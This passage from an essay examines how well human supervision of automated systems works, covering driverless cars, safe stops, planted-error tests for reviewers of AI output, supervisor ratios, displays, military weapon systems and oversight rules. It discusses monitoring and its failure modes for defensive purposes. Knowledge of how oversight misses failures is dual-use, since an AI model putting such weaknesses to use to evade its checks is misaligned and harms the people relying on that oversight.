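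Kalra added that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, so the best time is probably somewhere between the two extremes. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company that develops automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may leave out the harm done by people who supervise automation badly. This is a fair objection to using the estimates to argue for supervised cars. Both of RAND's examples start with cars that are already safer than human drivers, so they can't show whether to sell a car in the valley.

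But the reply doesn't justify waiting for perfect automation. A car that needs no supervisor and crashes 10% less often than people do would save lives immediately, even if its passengers slept. Young and Stanton thought in 2023 that driving without a human fallback was probably several decades away, but Waymo's driverless cars already crash much less often than people do in the cities where they operate.

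A better argument for using partly automated cars is that supervised use might bring full automation sooner. Suppose supervised cars raise road deaths by 5% for ten years, which adds half a year's worth of deaths. If the experience brings a driverless fleet one year sooner, and that fleet cuts deaths by 80%, it prevents 0.8 years' worth, more than supervised use added. If supervised cars raise deaths by 10%, they add more deaths than the earlier fleet prevents. Waymo's use of paid safety drivers suggests that a company may be able to get this experience without having millions of owners supervise its cars.

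Aviation is also evidence against a strict version of the principle. Young and Stanton cite Wiener and Curry's argument that cockpit automation had already passed its best point by 1980. Accident rates have fallen so much since then that more people would probably have died if automation had stayed at its 1980 level, even if warnings and flight limits account for part of the drop.

Where a single failure could do unlimited harm, the principle rules out automating for a very long time, because nobody could test the machine on enough real cases to show that its worst failures were rare enough.

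### A small area and a safe stop

A company can also automate the whole task, but only in some places or conditions, as Waymo does. The machine then encounters fewer situations it can't handle, and when it does encounter one, it stops instead of handing control to a passenger.

Whether a safe stop is better than a supervisor depends on how many of its own failures the machine recognises and how much harm a stop does. Let d be the share of failures it recognises in time, and let s be the harm from a stop as a fraction of the harm from a missed failure. The average harm per failure is then

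(1 − d) + ds,

compared with m for a supervisor whose successful takeovers do no harm. If the machine recognises 90% of its failures and a stop does 1% as much harm as a crash, the total is 10.9%. Stopping is then better than a supervisor who misses more than about 11% of failures. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages missed far more than that, but airline crews who lost their airspeed readings probably missed less.

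The harm from a stop also depends on what else is happening. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble during San Francisco's blackout was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had its cars request remote confirmation as a precaution when it began operating, and this had worked in smaller power cuts. With a larger fleet and a larger blackout, the same precaution led to blocked streets. If such conditions raised s to 50%, the average harm per failure in the example would be 55%, and even a supervisor who missed half of the failures would result in less harm.

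Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that stalled robotaxis could hold up emergency crews in a disaster. During the blackout, Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. A parked car does much less harm than one stopped in a traffic lane, but someone has to recognise early enough that the whole fleet needs to park.

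This strategy leaves people outside the area without service. It also works only for systems that can stop, so it suits a market, which can pause trading, but not an aircraft in flight.

### Letting the machine check the person

Young and Stanton suggest using the technology's sensors to help drivers while people wait for full automation. For example, part of the case for adaptive cruise control was that more than a quarter of road collisions are rear-end crashes. The same equipment could instead tell drivers when they are too close to the car ahead and leave them to slow down. Clearer brake lights might also help, and they need no automation.

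With this arrangement, the machine has to catch the person's mistakes. Machines don't get bored, so a warning system keeps monitoring just as closely when the driver rarely makes a mistake. This may be why emergency braking and terrain warnings have had clearer benefits than systems that people have to watch.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment in which people operated a simulated NASA robotic arm by hand, with the help of an on-screen line showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After people had practiced for several hours and completed six trials without a failure, the system received the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards also failed. People using the autopilot had performed best until then, but they coped worst with the failure. The line improved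 routine performance less than the autopilot did, but people who used it coped with the failure almost as well as those working by hand.

The main drawback is therefore the loss of some of the routine benefit. A driver who gets only warnings, for example, still has to drive. People may also respond to better information by taking more risks, a concern Young and Stanton mention about systems that improve drivers' vision.

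Advice is also useless when people have no time to act on it. A warning could not have helped Knight Capital's staff much, because their software was trading too fast. Where harm can spread, the machine must be able to block an action, such as a trade that exceeds a firm's limit. A wrongly blocked trade does some harm, but usually much less than a bankruptcy.

### Practice and planted errors

Employers can also automate most of the work but have people do some cases by hand. This keeps people in practice, but they make more mistakes on those cases than they would with the machine.

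As machines improve, it makes sense to move manual practice from real cases into simulators, where mistakes do no harm. Suppose a machine fails in 10 of every 10,000 cases and its supervisors miss 60% of the failures, so 6 cases go wrong. People working by hand get 20 in 10,000 wrong. If the supervisors do a tenth of the cases by hand, and this practice halves their miss rate to 30%, the total number of errors falls from 6 to 4.7. But if the machine fails only half as often, the same practice raises the total from 3 to about 3.4.

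Simulator practice has to resemble the real problem. Flight 447's co-pilots had rehearsed unreliable airspeed, but at low altitude and without the alarms. The experienced Boeing pilots described earlier had more trouble diagnosing failures than flying by hand, so hours of ordinary manual flying would not have been enough for them either. A new kind of financial crisis is even harder to rehearse.

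Airports give screeners another kind of practice. Software adds pictures of weapons or bombs to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of real bags, then tells the screener immediately whether they spotted the planted item. Otherwise, screeners might work for years without seeing a bomb.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether planted targets help people find the real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0% of the real targets in ordinary searches and 75.6% when the researchers added searches with planted targets. Misses fell by about a quarter, with no significant change in false alarms.

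But the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, every planted target was the same letter, and people became no better at finding the other target letter. A hospital that plants only wrong doses in an AI's prescriptions may therefore not help its doctors notice a missing allergy warning.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared having two people read every image with having a single reader who spent the time saved on images with planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, readers who saw planted targets found more of the tumours that were not planted but also raised more false alarms, and were about equally good at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but they tested only 14 initial readers in each experiment, and airports plant far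 fewer targets. Extra false alarms also matter less in baggage screening, where they lead to a bag search, than in medicine, where they may lead to a biopsy.

Planted targets can also measure m. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who scored better on these images also found more of the prohibited items that undercover testers carried through security. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding a tester's item.

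The scores were too high, because screeners found planted items more often than real ones. They caught 79% of the items in the undercover tests. Earlier research found that about a third of planted images look unrealistic, which makes some of them easy to spot. Since all the screeners saw planted images, the study can't show how much planting improved their detection. But it shows that an employer can learn something about supervisors' performance without waiting for a disaster.

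The same method could work for people who check an AI's documents. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 documents a day, and one in 10,000 contains a serious error. The reviewer would need about 50 years to see 250 real errors. If the employer planted errors in 3% of the documents, the reviewer would see 250 in about eight weeks. That would be enough to estimate a miss rate of 20% to within about five percentage points, if the planted errors resembled real ones. Software would have to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed, which is easy in a document but not in a moving car. No airline could plant an engine failure on a flight with passengers.

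### One supervisor for many machines

Someone who supervises one machine that fails once every 100 days gets little practice at taking over, but someone who supervises 100 of them can expect one takeover a day. Steve Waldman suggested 50 drones per pilot for this reason, and the arrangement also saves labour.

One supervisor can't watch 100 machines closely, so each machine has to alert the supervisor when it detects a failure. The supervisor then gets better at handling the failures that machines detect, but has almost no chance of catching the rest. If the machines detect 90% of their failures and the supervisor resolves 95% of those and none of the others, 14.5% of all failures go unresolved. Undetected failures account for 10 of those percentage points, so more practice can remove only the other 4.5.

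The number of machines each person supports varies widely. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Human Progress reports that China long required about one assistant for every three cars but has since loosened the rule. If each request takes a minute, 70 assistants can keep up as long as each car needs help no more than once every 43 minutes on average. In practice they need some spare capacity, because requests arrive unevenly.

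Simultaneous failures are rare if machines fail independently. Suppose one supervisor oversees 100 machines that together need one takeover in an average ten-hour day, and each takeover lasts ten minutes. The chance that another machine fails during a given takeover is about 1.7%, so this happens roughly once in 60 working days. But if a storm stops all 100 machines at once, the last one waits sixteen and a half hours for help. With a second supervisor, it still waits about eight hours.

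A fixed ratio of supervisors to machines is a poor safety standard unless the operator also plans for days when unusually many machines need help at once. The operator could keep staff in reserve, limit how many machines work in one area, or make sure that machines can get out of the way without help. No practical number of supervisors would be enough for failures that can spread without limit, such as a run on many banks at once.

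US Senator Ed Markey opened an inquiry into remote assistance at seven companies in February 2026. His office reported that signal delays between cars and remote operators differed among the companies, and that each company apparently decided for itself how much delay was safe. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote operator, but a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this. If a car does follow bad advice, one careless operator can cause failures in many cars that were driving correctly, which raises v.

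### Showing what the machine is doing

Norman thought the main problem was poor feedback. If he was right, designers could keep the automation and improve the display. Wickens describes a test of this by Fitri Trapsilawati, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used software that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. The advice was good at first, but then it directed one aircraft into the path of another. Controllers normally see traffic from above, as on a map. Half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes and the path the software recommended.

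The extra view slightly improved routine performance, improved situation awareness, and greatly reduced the harm from the first bad recommendation. This is encouraging because the software still did as much of the work. But the study tested only one kind of display and one kind of mistake, and the extra view showed exactly the information people needed to notice that mistake. Designers can't always know in advance what information people will need.

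Other systems might show their confidence instead, so that people know which answers to check. Suppose an AI marks a tenth of its answers as uncertain, and these contain 80% of its errors. A person who checks only the marked answers, and catches 90% of the errors in them, misses 28% of all errors while doing a tenth of the work of checking every answer. If the marked answers contain only 30% of the errors, the person misses 73%. A confidence signal is therefore useful only if the AI is seldom both confident and wrong. Users need to test this, and occasionally checking a random sample of the confident answers would help.

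Displays cost relatively little, and they can reduce both wrong overrides and missed failures. The main objection is that they give the supervisor more to read. They also depend on good data. In the robotic arm experiment, the guidance line and the hazard warning failed together, and on Flight 447 the airspeed display was one of the things that failed.

### Organising for doubt

Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army has used its Patriot weapon system and how the US Navy has used Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles with radar and can fire without a human decision, although a person can stop them. The comparison suggests that much depends on the organisation around a machine.

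The Army told its Patriot crews to use automatic firing by default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said its training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews another reason to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, they misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and a person approved the wrong target.

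The Navy prefers to have humans make the decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

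The Patriot crews failed to correct a machine that was wrong, which counts towards m, while the *Vincennes* crew disregarded one that was right, which counts towards v. Training people to doubt a machine can reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second. These cases don't show which service had the safer approach, because we don't know how many correct decisions each crew made or how many mistakes it prevented.

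People who doubt the machine may also still be willing to act. The Navy's manual told sailors to get other aircraft to look at an unidentified contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short and it didn't identify itself correctly. When a mistake could start a war, what people do by default when they are unsure matters more than whether they doubt the machine. Waiting lowers the risk of shooting down an airliner but raises the risk of being hit by a missile.

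People who doubt a system also need a way to reach someone who can act on their concerns. Kahn and colleagues mention the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. They all used the same system, but the Post Office found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was faulty. An independent office that investigated complaints about the software might have helped more than extra training for its users.

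### Do the rules ask whether oversight works?

Many rules require human oversight, but few require anyone to measure how well it works. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act names automation bias as a danger these people should know about. For some uses of face recognition and similar technology, two people must separately confirm a match, though two people who trust the same software may approve the same wrong match. The Act's article on oversight doesn't set a maximum rate of missed errors or require a test with planted errors.

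Senator Markey's office announced plans in 2026 for a law on remote operators of driverless cars. The law would set standards for the operators' location, qualifications and connection delay, and require companies to report more. These reports could provide evidence of how well remote operators perform, but only if they cover the problems operators solved as well as those they didn't.

Airport security already has a more demanding rule. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold, as Buser and colleagues explain. Using these scores fairly takes a lot of data. At the airport they studied, about 100 planted images per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, but decisions about individuals required at least 159 in the first six months. By the end of the four years studied, that minimum had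 risen to 324 because screeners' scores had become so similar. More than 80% of screeners hadn't seen that many in six months.

A similar rule for AI could require employers to plant errors in the AI's output, report what share their reviewers catch, and repeat the test after each major update. The test should also count the correct answers that reviewers overrule. Otherwise, an employer could get a perfect score by telling reviewers to reject everything.
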